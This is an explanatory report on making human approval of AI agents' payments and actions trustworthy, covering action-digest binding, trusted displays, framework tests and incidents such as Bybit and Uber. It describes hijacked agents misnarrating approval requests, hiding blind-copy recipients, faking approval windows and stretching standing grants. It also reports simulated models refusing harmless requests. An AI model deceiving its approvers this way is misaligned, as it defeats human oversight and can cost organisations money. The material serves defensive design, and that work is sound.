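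All four flaws changed what people saw. Software that checked the sender's account ID would probably have been unaffected, but the manager could have received a notification in the finance director's name telling her to approve the £48,000 payment. Her answer would then have passed every check on the sender, because it came from the right person.

### Forged email

Email offers the same four grades of evidence. Senders can enter any name, and the original email protocol also lets sending software put any address in the "From" line.

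Three later standards make sender addresses harder to forge. SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM lets the sending system sign each message. DMARC lets the domain's owner ask other mail systems to reject messages when neither check matches the visible sender address.

Together these show that a message came through a mail system the domain's owner authorized, but not which employee wrote it. They also don't stop a thief who registers a domain one letter different from the company's and sets up all three standards correctly. A thief with the manager's password can write from her real mailbox and pass every check, as could one who announced new bank details from the supplier's hijacked account. Two standards, S/MIME and OpenPGP, let individuals sign their email, but neither has become common in ordinary business.

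An approval link doesn't prove who opened it. If the manager forwards the email, anyone who receives it can use the link to approve. Some mail filters also open links automatically to check for malicious pages, so if opening the link is enough to approve a payment, a filter could approve it without any human involvement. A safer link leads to a page where the manager logs in and confirms. The email then serves only as a notification, and the login provides the evidence of who approved.

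### Cloned voices and call-backs

Callers can fake the number that appears on a phone, and they could once choose the name shown for them on a Teams call. A familiar voice used to be better evidence, but software can now imitate one from a short recording, and it can fake video too.

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected a scam but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Police believed that the thieves had made the video in advance from public footage. The people on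 screen gave instructions but hardly interacted with the employee. Arup later confirmed that it was the company involved.

The employee rightly distrusted the first message, but the call removed that doubt. Calling head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

This precaution is known as a call-back, and ringing the supplier on its old number is another example. It can work even when nobody recognizes a fake voice, because a thief would also have to control the real person's phone line. Charikov and Vanunu also recommend confirming sensitive requests by a separate route, especially ones involving money.

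A phone approval is better evidence when the payment service calls the approver than when the approver calls the agent. If someone phones the agent's voice line and claims to be the finance manager, the caller's number and voice are both weak evidence. If the payment service instead calls the number in the manager's staff record, it is at least calling her line, as long as nobody has tampered with the record. A thief who has transferred her number to another SIM card, or forwarded her calls, could still answer.

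### The invoice in the finance channel

Suppose the agent posts the £48,000 request in the company's finance channel and notes that the supplier's bank details changed last week. The manager, who is on a train, replies within a minute. An auditor can later find the question, the answer and any discussion in one thread. The buyer who deals with this supplier would not see a private prompt on the manager's phone, however secure, but may see this post and reply that nobody at the supplier had mentioned a new bank.

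But if the manager answers within a minute and the money leaves immediately, a colleague has almost no time to object. The company could hold the payment for an hour after her approval, but it would lose much of the speed and would still rely on someone reading the channel. The accounts of chat-ops include no figures for how often colleagues catch a bad request. GitHub and Haacked describe engineers investigating faults, when people are probably paying more attention than they would to a routine invoice.

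The shared record also has gaps. When someone edits a message in a Claude Tag thread, the agent receives both versions. But when someone deletes a reply, Anthropic says, the agent gets no notice and keeps the version it has already read. The thread an auditor sees in Slack can therefore differ from the transcript Anthropic stores, and administrators have no page that shows the transcript's individual messages. OpenClaw privately sends the owner approval requests for some sensitive group commands and leaves only a short acknowledgement in the group. This protects confidential details but also hides them from colleagues who might have spotted a problem.

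If the money goes to a thief and the manager denies having approved the payment, the thread shows only that the "yes" came from her account. Another app could have sent it, or someone at her desk, or the agent itself if it was running on her laptop.

The company can keep the discussion in the channel and move the approval elsewhere. The agent posts the request where the buyer can see it, and the manager approves it with the passkey on her phone, so access to her Slack account is no longer enough to approve the request. Before she approves it, the buyer can call the supplier on the number the company already had and ask about the new bank.

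## Tying an approval to one exact action

When the manager approves with a passkey, her phone signs a challenge that may be just a random number. A valid signature then proves that the approval came from her phone, but not which action it was for. If the agent asked to pay £48,000 and then sent £84,000 to a different account, the signature would still be valid. Binding prevents this by tying an approval to one exact action, so that the approval is void if any detail changes.

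### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European law already requires something similar for online payments and calls it dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank or other payment provider must:

- make the payer aware of the amount and the payee
- generate an authentication code specific to that amount and payee
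- accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to
- treat the code as invalid if either one changes

The Commission's reason, given in the regulation's third recital (reproduced by EU Monitor), is that remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud. The recital doesn't describe the frauds, but a familiar one uses malicious software on the customer's computer. The customer enters the right account number, the software replaces it before it reaches the bank, and an ordinary one-time code authorizes the payment to the thief. A linked code would fail because the payee has changed.

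The Commission did not require a particular technology. The fourth recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), permits one-time passwords and digital signatures, among other methods. The European Banking Authority, or EBA, adds that the payer's device need not compute the code. A bank could presumably compute it on its own server and text it to the customer. But an agent that reads the manager's texts could then request a payment to a thief and approve it with the code linked to that payment.

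If the supplier bills due this week go out as a batch, Article 5 ties the code to the total and to the specified payees. Read literally, this would let someone move £10,000 from one supplier on the list to another without voiding the code. Batches are also awkward in practice because one file might contain thousands of account numbers, as someone pointed out in a question to the EBA.

Article 5 refers to the payee's identity and doesn't mention account numbers. In the invoice example, only the supplier's account changes, so a code linked to the name alone would remain valid for the new account. The manager might never receive such a code anyway, because Article 17 lets providers skip the procedure for business customers on dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators accept that those systems are at least as secure.

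### Computing a digest of the action

Many of an agent's actions have important details besides a payee and an amount. An email may blind-copy a second recipient, and the harm from a deletion depends on the folder. Kodathala and colleagues therefore tie each approval to every detail of the action. In their reference design, the agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, a program that runs on a separate machine and carries them out.

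The gateway first rewrites each call in one standard form, since two programs can list the same details in a different order or with different spacing. It follows a published rule for JSON, a common text format for structured data. A simplified version of the invoice payment might look like this:

```
{"account":"31926819","amount":"48000.00","currency":"GBP","payee":"supplier-117","tool":"pay"}
```

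The gateway then computes a digest of this text with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

$$h = \mathrm{SHA\text{-}256}(\text{action})$$

The digest is 256 bits long however long the action is, so a single digest could cover every account number and amount in a batch of thousands. Anyone who has the action can recompute the digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find another action with the same digest.

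Now change the last digit of the account number from 9 to 8:

```
{"account":"31926818","amount":"48000.00","currency":"GBP","payee":"supplier-117","tool":"pay"}
```

The two texts differ by one character, but their digests will typically differ in about half of their bits. Call the new digest $h'$. The approval then goes through these steps:

1. The gateway stores the original payment and its digest $h$. It gives the agent only an identifier for the request.
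2. It creates a challenge from $h$, the identifier and a number it has not used before.
3. The manager's phone displays the payment and, if she agrees, signs the challenge with her passkey.
4. The gateway checks the signature with her public key.
5. The agent comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the stored payment.

Leaving out a fixed label, the challenge is

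$$c = \mathrm{SHA\text{-}256}(h, \mathit{id}, n, g)$$

where $\mathit{id}$ is the identifier, $n$ is the one-time number and $g$ is empty unless the manager also agrees to later payments.

If a hijacked agent submits the account ending in 8, the gateway computes $h'$, finds it doesn't match $h$, and refuses. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway pays the account ending in 9, because that is the payment it stored.

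Binding covers only what the standard form contains. Suppose the form held the supplier's ID but no account number, and the payment software looked up the account just before paying. Someone who edited the supplier's record between the approval and the payment could divert the money without changing the digest. The form therefore needs the final account number. For the same reason, the researchers' gateway expands file paths and, where it can, follows links to the actual file before it computes the digest.

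In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) proposes a similar mechanism as an internet standard. The approver uses their key to sign the action's digest together with a one-time number, the intended audience and the period during which the approval is valid.

### Single use and expiry

Binding alone wouldn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice, because the second payment has the same details and could have the same digest. The identifier and the one-time number make each approval distinct. The gateway checks an approval and marks it as used in a single step, so two requests that arrive together can't both succeed. Article 4 of the European regulation similarly requires a provider to accept each code only once.

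An approval should also expire. The manager might approve the invoice at nine and learn at noon that the supplier never changed banks. If a fault has delayed the payment and her approval is still valid, the agent could still send the money. Microsoft's sample policy for its Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces rules on what agents do, requires two approvals and sets a 30-minute timeout. A shorter limit leaves less time for circumstances to change, but a manager who answers late has to start again.

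### Standing grants

Asking about every payment takes time, so many products let the user give a standing grant, and some of these grants are broad. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny", and a tool on "Always Allow" runs without prompting the user. The same setting on a payment tool would allow payments of any amount to any account, unless another rule restricted them.

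Payment law is narrower. Article 13 of the regulation lets a bank skip the code for payments to anyone on a list of trusted beneficiaries that the payer has created, and Article 14 does the same for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The bank must still require full authentication when the payer creates or changes the list or the series. Article 13 itself sets no maximum amount, so a mistake on the list could be expensive.

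The researchers' gateway limits a grant further. If the manager ticks "allow similar", the gateway bases the grant on the payment she has just approved and puts the grant's digest in the challenge as $g$, so her signature covers it. The account stays fixed, but the amount can vary up to a cap, and free text such as a payment reference can vary up to a set length. Each grant also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time.

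*Provable Authority* (2026) makes a similar proposal. An agent may act alone within a bounded grant, but a person must approve the exact digest, with a biometric check such as a fingerprint, for a new payee, a changed destination or a higher value. Under either scheme, a grant for the supplier's old account wouldn't cover a payment to the new one.

Carelessly approving a grant can cost the company much more than carelessly approving one action. If the manager wrongly approves the £48,000 payment, the company loses at most £48,000. If she wrongly approves a grant for five payments of up to that amount, it could lose £240,000, unless the grant sets a lower limit on the total.

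Kodathala and colleagues found a related effect in a simulation where a hijacked agent tried to use a grant for status emails to reach a new recipient. They simulated a careless approver with a program that approved requests without reading them 30% of the time. When the program could approve only one action at a time, the attack succeeded in 30% of trials. When it could also choose "allow similar", the success rate rose to 70%, because a careless approval of the grant also covered later uses. The 30% success rate reflects the carelessness the researchers built in, and the 70% is a rough estimate because each condition had only 20 trials.

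A more attentive simulated approver missed the changed recipient a fifth of the time without the grant. The attack never succeeded when the grant was used, presumably because software, rather than the approver, checked the recipient. The manager should therefore consider a grant when she has time to read it, because a tick box beside the Approve button makes it easy to agree in a hurry.

### How binding performed in tests

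Kodathala and colleagues compared their gateway with an unbound design that also required a passkey signature on a phone. In the unbound design, the signature covered the agent's run or session without naming an action. The researchers tried four kinds of change or reuse after the approval:

- changing the details of the action
- using one approval twice
- extending a standing grant to a new recipient
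- changing which file a file name led to

All four attacks succeeded every time against the unbound design and never against the fully bound one. One-time codes also failed every time against changed details and redirected file names. The researchers expected this, since an approval that doesn't name an action can be used for any action. The result follows from the design, so the small number of trials hardly matters. For the same reason, moving an approval to a secure phone is not enough if the signature doesn't cover the payment.

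They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks across any number of sessions. It proved the binding and single-use properties under the stated assumptions. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed.

Commercial and open-source software does less well. The researchers examined the approval steps in ten agent frameworks and could measure binding in eight. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed:

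| Framework | Runs only the approved action | Runs it only once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | In part |
| AutoGen (code approval) | Yes | Yes |
| Model Context Protocol SDK | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | In part | In part |
| LangGraph | No | In part |
| Agno | No | In part |
| Pydantic AI | No | In part |
| CrewAI (tool-call approval) | No | Yes |

The failures vary in severity, and the researchers rated CrewAI's as low. An earlier report by Arun Kumar listed 3.0.9 as the last affected version of Agno, but the researchers found the same problem in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested. "In part" in the last column means the framework normally used an approval only once but could run the action twice in some circumstances.

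The results describe each framework's documented approval step, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which are some of the best-known coding agents. By their reading, none of the ten frameworks produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify, so an auditor looking into the invoice would have to trust the company's own records.

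### Google's and Microsoft's designs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) binds purchases in much the same way. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google released the first version in 2025 and in April 2026 added support for purchases made while the user is away.

The protocol uses signed authorizations called mandates. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a camera. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists the purchase and the price, and the agent prepares two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorized the purchase. The payment mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the credential provider, the firm that releases the payment details. Both contain the same digest of the merchant's checkout, so a payment mandate for one checkout won't work for another. The mandates are valid only after the user approves them on a trusted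 surface, a screen that a language model does not control.

If the user won't be there when the agent buys the camera, she can approve open mandates instead. These set limits such as a budget and name a key that belongs to the agent. The agent later uses that key to sign closed mandates for one checkout, and the merchant and the credential provider check them against her limits. An open mandate therefore works like a limited standing grant. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that still gives the agent time to finish.

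The specification also forbids the agent to retry an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected and the agent received that rejection. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker that might break this rule, so the firms that receive the mandates need to enforce single use themselves. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2 rejected every binding attack they ran, but that a budget limited total spending only if the company running the software added up earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments that were each under the budget both went through.

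Microsoft's action-bound approval design, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, covers actions of any kind. It computes a digest of the whole action, uses up the approval when the action runs, and refuses the action if a check fails. According to Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the company already refused actions when a policy check ended in an error. The design also does not accept a language model's output in place of a person's approval.

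Kodathala and colleagues call Microsoft's design the strongest outside design they tested. A changed action failed the digest check, and an approval worked only once. The main technical weakness was that Microsoft's software writes some decimal numbers differently from the published JSON rule. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. That error would block a valid action but would not let an altered one through.

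AP2 can produce the user's signature on the purchase, which the merchant or a bank can check later. Microsoft's design keeps a tamper-evident log but doesn't include the approver's signature on the action.

### Valid signatures on unwanted payments

Aviv and colleagues accept that AP2 protects a transaction after the user signs it. They object that an attacker can influence the agent beforehand, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the user wanted the result. They identified 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight as high-risk, assuming no extra safeguards. Because no complete public deployment was available, they demonstrated the high-risk threats on a system they built.

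In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Misleading terms from the merchant and a weakened check inside the agent lead the agent to request an $80 limit with no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen presents the higher limit as room for checkout costs, and the user agrees. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

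Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, also object that AP2 signs the transaction but does not protect the decision behind it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which examines the evidence merchants' websites can supply, likewise treats payment mandates as strong evidence of the facts signed in them, but not of whether the cart matched the person's request.

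A mismatch can also arise after the user signs. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines cryptocurrency wallet payments, where the mandate may be tied to one order while the wallet's separate signature permits something else.

Binding is still useful, although the objection is correct. Without binding, a user who understood the camera purchase perfectly could still end up paying for something else. Binding ensures that the payment matches what she signed, but she needs other protection against signing the wrong thing.

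In a dispute, a signature proves only which data the key signed. According to the AP2 specification, verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but this depends on the screen having shown the mandate accurately. If the new account on the invoice belongs to a thief, the company would hold a valid signature from a manager who had been deceived.

For the camera purchase, Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, outside the language model, that rejects any limit above the one the user gave. They also want the approval screen to show the exact maximum and to state when the mandate doesn't restrict who can receive the money.

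## Showing the approver the real action

Binding did not correct the approval screen that misled the camera buyer. A second principle, "what you see is what you sign", requires the screen to show the signer exactly what the signature covers.

Banks use the principle to protect customers whose computers may be infected. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen describe the usual arrangement in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*. The customer types a payment into her computer. The bank sends the main details back by a secure route to a device it trusts, such as a card reader, along with a one-time code. She compares the two sets of details and enters the code only if they match. If malicious software changes the payment on its way to the bank, the device will show the changed version.

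Many agents write the approval request themselves, so the approver has to rely on the agent's description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues show how this can go wrong in their formal model. The agent requests a payment of 500 to an attacker but describes it as "send 5 to alice". The approver believes the description and taps Approve. Her phone signs the digest of the real payment, so the signature is valid and the attacker gets 500.

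A narrated request is one whose text the agent wrote. A trusted display takes its text from the action itself, so it would have shown the real payment. But it protects the approver only if she reads it and notices what is wrong, and studies of bank customers suggest that people often don't.

### Checking account numbers

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, participants played customers of a simulated online bank and confirmed each transfer with a code from a text message, which also listed the payment details. In some transfers the researchers changed the destination account, as malicious software might, so the message showed a different account number from the one the participant meant to pay.

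*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21% of the attacks succeeded when half the digits had changed, and 61% when only one digit in eight had changed. iTnews describes the first version as changing five or more digits.

The account number on the £48,000 invoice also has eight digits, so a manager who has to spot a 9 changed to an 8 faces the same task as the second group. But a thief will rarely own an account whose number is one digit away from the supplier's, so the 21% is probably a better guide to real thefts. International account numbers are longer and harder to compare.

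Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects*, ran a smaller test online. Participants received an email with an account to pay and an amount, which they entered on a fictional bank's website. The server altered each payment with a probability of 50%. In the researchers' example, it changed a single digit. A second email, standing in for a secure channel, then listed the payment details the bank had received and gave a code.

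The participants handled 68 payments this way, and the server altered 33 of them. They rejected 23 of the altered payments and authorized 10, or 30%. They seemed to pay more attention after catching one alteration, although the researchers don't know how long the effect lasts. They also had far more reason to check than a finance manager, because about half of their payments were altered, while a finance manager might go years without seeing a diverted payment. A real approver would probably miss more than 30% of changes this small.

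Some customers don't know what they are supposed to compare. In *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*, a German dissertation on mobile banking, Haupert (2019) reports a user study in which participants often didn't know which steps mattered for security. They checked payments incorrectly or skipped the check. Haupert partly blames banks for giving customers misleading information. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) describe the problem as user confusion.

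A customer could easily get confused because the same payment appears in several places. If malicious software has also changed the number on her computer screen, it will match the number on her phone, so she has to compare the phone with the original invoice. Haupert and Gabert (2019) point out in *Short Paper* that Europe's dynamic linking rule doesn't deal with all the human and technical weaknesses in a payment.

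An agent makes the comparison even harder. A bank customer has typed the account number herself, but the finance manager may never have seen it before the agent asks for her approval. If the agent chose the wrong account, the laptop and the phone will both show that account. She has to find the right number somewhere else. If she asks the agent to open an earlier invoice, a hijacked agent could show her a forged one.

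### Entering the details instead of checking them

Kiljan and colleagues think that banks should not ask customers to make this comparison at all. It requires people to process the same details twice, and the security of the payment then depends on a task that people do badly. They propose a different scheme, "what you enter is what you sign", which works like this:

1. The customer types the account number and the amount into a trusted device that the bank has given her.
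2. The device adds a signature or a similar security tag and turns the result into a single code.
3. She copies the code into her computer, which sends it to the bank.
4. The bank checks the tag and reads the payment details from the code.

Malicious software on the computer can block the code, but if it changes the code, the bank's check will fail. The check will also fail if the customer miscopies the code, so the bank asks her to try again. Because she copies the code by hand, the device needs no connection to the computer, which leaves malicious software with fewer ways to attack the device.

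The main drawback is that the user has to copy a code longer than an ordinary one-time code, because it contains the payment as well as the security tag. The researchers suggest that a smartphone could scan it as a QR code instead. The scheme also can't verify whether the account number the user types came from a genuine invoice or a thief's letter.

The manager could limit this step to supplier accounts that are new or have changed, because the agent would save her little work if she had to enter every payment this way. She would call the supplier on the phone number she already had and type the new account number into her phone as the supplier read it out. The payment software would compare her entry with the agent's request and block the payment if they differed. Later payments to the same account could rely on the same call and entry.

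Alzomai and colleagues also proposed having software compare the transaction details. The customer photographs the computer screen with her phone, which reads the text in the picture and compares it with the details in the bank's message. Twelve people made 60 attempts with an iPhone 3GS, and 49 of the photographs produced usable text. Today's phones should do better. However, the design is less useful with agents. If an agent requested the wrong account, the same wrong number would appear on the screen and in the bank's message, so the phone would report a match.

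### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time, and it began with approvals from Bybit's staff. The FBI attributed it to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, according to news reports cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

The money was in a cold wallet, a store of cryptocurrency kept offline. At least three people had to sign each transaction with their own keys. They used a website run by Safe{Wallet} to collect the signatures.

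The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports on an investigation by the security firm Sygnia. The attackers seem to have broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to add code to the website. Copies of that code were still in Chrome's stored files, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Someone removed the code from the website two minutes after the theft.

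Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, a report for the security firm NCC Group, work out from the code how it deceived the signers:

1. A signer opened what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets.
2. The code checked whether the wallet and the signer were among its targets at Bybit. For everyone else, the website worked normally.
3. It saved a copy of the genuine transaction and put a different one in its place.
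4. The signer approved, and the signer's wallet signed the replacement.
5. The code restored the genuine details but kept the signature on the replacement.

The replacement looked like a transfer of zero tokens. It actually ran a small program, written by the attackers, that changed the address from which the cold wallet loaded its controlling software. The wallet then ran the attackers' software, which let them empty it.

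Nobody has published a recording of what the signers saw, so Rivas and colleagues partly reconstruct it. The website probably showed the transfer the signers expected, while their hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys, received the replacement transaction. Some wallets could have displayed its fields, but the important part was a long string of letters and digits that people can't read. Others would have required the signers to approve it without seeing the fields.

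One field did offer a clue, because it contained a 1, meaning "run another program with the wallet's authority", instead of the 0 in Bybit's usual transfers. But Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field only a month earlier, so a signer who noticed it might still have approved.

An expert interviewed by Communications of the ACM said that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful review of the data could have prevented the theft, but they also emphasize that the data was not human-readable, which seems the more useful explanation. To check the transaction, a signer would have had to decode it with a separate tool, and a company can't expect that of people approving what looks like a routine transfer.

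Binding did not prevent the theft, because the signatures covered the replacement exactly and the network carried out what the signers had signed. Requiring several people to approve, each with a separate key, did not help either, because they all relied on the same website to see what they were signing. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* identifies this manipulation of the signers' screens as what was new about the attack. Earlier attacks of this type had exploited only the way the wallet's protocol worked.

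Rivas and colleagues think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only transfer money. A hardware wallet could then have displayed each transaction as an amount and a recipient. They also suggest that a separate internal service could have checked each transaction against the company's rules before it went out.

Both suggestions apply to agents. An approver can understand "pay £48,000 to this account", but if the agent asks to run a 200-line script that makes the payment, she can't judge it even if it is displayed accurately. A company can avoid the problem by giving the agent a payment tool with a few clearly named fields and letting it make payments only through that tool.

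### Translating a request into plain language

When an action has to stay complicated, software can try to explain it. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, tested this with cryptocurrency wallets, which ask their owners, often in technical language, to sign requests from websites.

The researchers surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced users. When a request arrived, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% checked the recipient, but few looked at details such as when the permission would expire. The researchers then showed 30 people eight mock requests. Forty percent said they would sign a phishing request, and 47% said they would sign an ordinary login. The difference would have been much larger if people could tell the two apart.

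For the main experiment, Qin and Duan built software that reads a request and adds a panel next to it. The panel states in a sentence what will happen, lists the important details and gives the request a green, yellow or red risk label. One group of participants saw an imitation of MetaMask, a popular wallet, and the other saw the same screens with the panel. These are the shares who chose to sign:

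| Request | Risk | Ordinary screen | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organization | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the panel, people signed more of the safe requests and fewer of the dangerous ones. Qin and Duan report that overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. But more than one in six people signed the phishing request despite the explanation.

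The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the plain language, because the panel also showed a risk label for each request. Participants mentioned these labels more often than anything else. A label helps only when the software recognizes the danger, and an attacker would try to design a request that the software marks green.

There are also reasons for some caution about these numbers. The paper describes two groups of 64 but reports one of its statistical tests with 103 people, and the percentages in the table fit that smaller total. Two-thirds of participants had a background in IT, and nobody had real money at stake. Still, the effect on unlimited spending is large, and it would be surprising if a readable request were no better than an unreadable one.

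### Imitation windows

A trusted display is also useless if an attacker can draw a convincing copy of it. *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, a 2012 paper by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, reports a test of how easily people fall for such copies. The researchers paid 504 people to review three online games, and secretly ran the third game's website themselves. Visitors to that site saw a message that they needed extra software, then an imitation of a Windows or Mac password window drawn inside the web page.

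Of the 504 people, 142 typed something into the password box. Ninety-five of them, nearly a fifth of all participants, later admitted it was their real computer password. In a second experiment with one of the most effective imitations, 41 of 199 people did the same.

That imitation copied the window that Windows shows before installing software. The copy didn't dim the rest of the screen as the real window does, yet 57 of the 192 people assigned to versions of it in the first experiment gave away their passwords. Apparently many people don't notice when a security cue is missing.

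Many of the people who didn't enter their passwords hadn't recognized the window as a fake either. When the researchers asked 356 people why they had entered nothing, 173 said they thought the window was trying to steal their password, and 209 said they were worried about the software it offered to install. The people who became suspicious noticed a blank username or an off-center window, both of which an attacker could fix. One Mac user displayed all the open windows at once and saw that the password request was only part of a web page.

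Windows and macOS have changed since 2012, but a hijacked agent that controls a laptop can do more than a web page could, because it can draw anywhere on the screen. If the manager clicks Approve in a window the agent has drawn, the click never reaches the gateway. But the agent could use the window to collect her password, or place it over the real display so that she reads about one payment while approving another.

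The agent can't write to the screen of the approver's phone, which is a good reason to display the action there. Kodathala and colleagues did not test this advantage in their experiments with a second device. A passkey doesn't display what it signs, so the page that requests the signature must still show the action accurately.

### Narrated requests and trusted displays

Kodathala and colleagues compared the two kinds of request for agents in a simulation. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent has been hijacked and adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. In a narrated request, the agent describes the email correctly but leaves out the copy, so the approver can't tell that anything is wrong. The trusted display lists both recipients in its title and shows how many there are. The agent's explanation appears below, in a box marked as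 untrusted.

The researchers then ran the 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. In each one, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. Both designs tied the approval to the exact action, so the only relevant difference was what the approver could read.

Again, no human took part. One simulated approver was a program that compared everything on the display with what the user's task required. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.54 with a narrated request and 0.03 with the trusted display. The remaining successes were all actions that the system allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The researchers treat this approver as an upper limit on how well an approver could do, since it doesn't get tired and always has the task's correct requirements to check against.

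A second approver program relied on the agent's explanation whenever there was one, even when the trusted display showed the correct details. The display therefore made no difference, and the attack rate was 0.54 with both designs. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 0.05.

A real person would presumably fall somewhere between the two programs, but the simulation doesn't show where. The bank experiments give some reason for pessimism. Participants saw accurate details and no misleading explanation, yet they still missed between a fifth and three-fifths of the changes. Someone who is also reading a fluent, plausible paragraph from the agent may look at the account number even less.

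The agent's explanation is still useful, because the manager may want to know why the agent thinks the invoice is due and can't learn that from the payment details. Kodathala and colleagues recommend putting the agent's text, if it appears at all, in a box that stays closed until the approver opens it. She would then see the payment before the agent's reasons for it.

### How much to show

An accurate display can still leave out the detail that matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested a short display that showed only the payee and the amount, as traditional payment systems do. They used a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks things, and this time the agent's explanation was honest. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short display and 6% with the full one, because the short display didn't show an email's subject, text or extra recipients. For the £48,000 invoice, a short display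 would show the correct supplier and amount, but not the new account.

Showing the approver every detail makes a request slower to read and can hide the important part. Some of Qin and Duan's participants found the explanatory panel crowded, while others wanted to know why the software had labeled a request medium-risk. The panel also made people more reluctant to approve legitimate requests that carried some risk. The share who agreed to move or swap tokens fell from 73.1% to 51.0%.

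Attackers can also exploit a long display. Kodathala and colleagues list padding among the attacks that worked against real designs, along with misleading labels and displays that look the same for different actions. They advise designers to put every recipient in the title, make invisible characters visible, and ensure that different actions never look alike.

Extra detail can also cause false alarms. When the researchers showed the same displays to AI models, the models refused 16% of harmless requests on the trusted display and none on the narrated one. Most of the refusals happened because the test emails contained placeholder text, such as "report placeholder", which only the trusted display revealed. A manager might react the same way if her screen showed raw payment codes she had never seen, and she would have to ask someone what they meant.

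One way to keep the display short is to let software make the comparisons that people are bad at. For the invoice, it might read:

```
Pay £48,000.00 to supplier-117
To account:   31926819  (NEW)
Last paid to: 60418273
```

The second account number comes from the company's payment history, which the agent must not be able to edit. The manager no longer has to notice that the digits differ, because the display shows that the account is new. She only has to find out whether the supplier changed banks.

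## Approving without reading

Marking the supplier's account as new helps only if the manager reads the screen before she taps Approve. Password thieves have relied for years on people approving requests without reading them, and two large companies have published reports on what happened as a result.

### The Uber and Cisco break-ins

In September 2022, a contractor for Uber approved a login that an attacker had started. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and the contractor received an approval request each time. The requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached several employees' accounts, gained wider permissions in tools such as Slack, and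 got into a program that Uber's finance team used to manage some invoices.

Cisco had discovered a similar break-in that May. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research group, reports that the attacker took over an employee's personal Google account, which held a saved copy of the employee's Cisco password. The attacker then sent login requests to the employee's phone. Over several days, callers who claimed to work for support organizations the employee trusted also tried to persuade the employee to accept one. After the employee accepted a request, the attacker registered new devices for approving logins and later gained administrator access to several systems.

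Neither company published the wording of the prompts. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the usual kind, in which the user opens a notification on their phone and presses a button to approve. The service sends the notification only after someone has entered the right password, so an unexpected one may mean that the password has been stolen. A stranger could also use the login to register more devices. A prompt that just asks the user to approve a login doesn't include either warning. In Cisco's case, registering more devices turned approval of one login into something close to standing permission.

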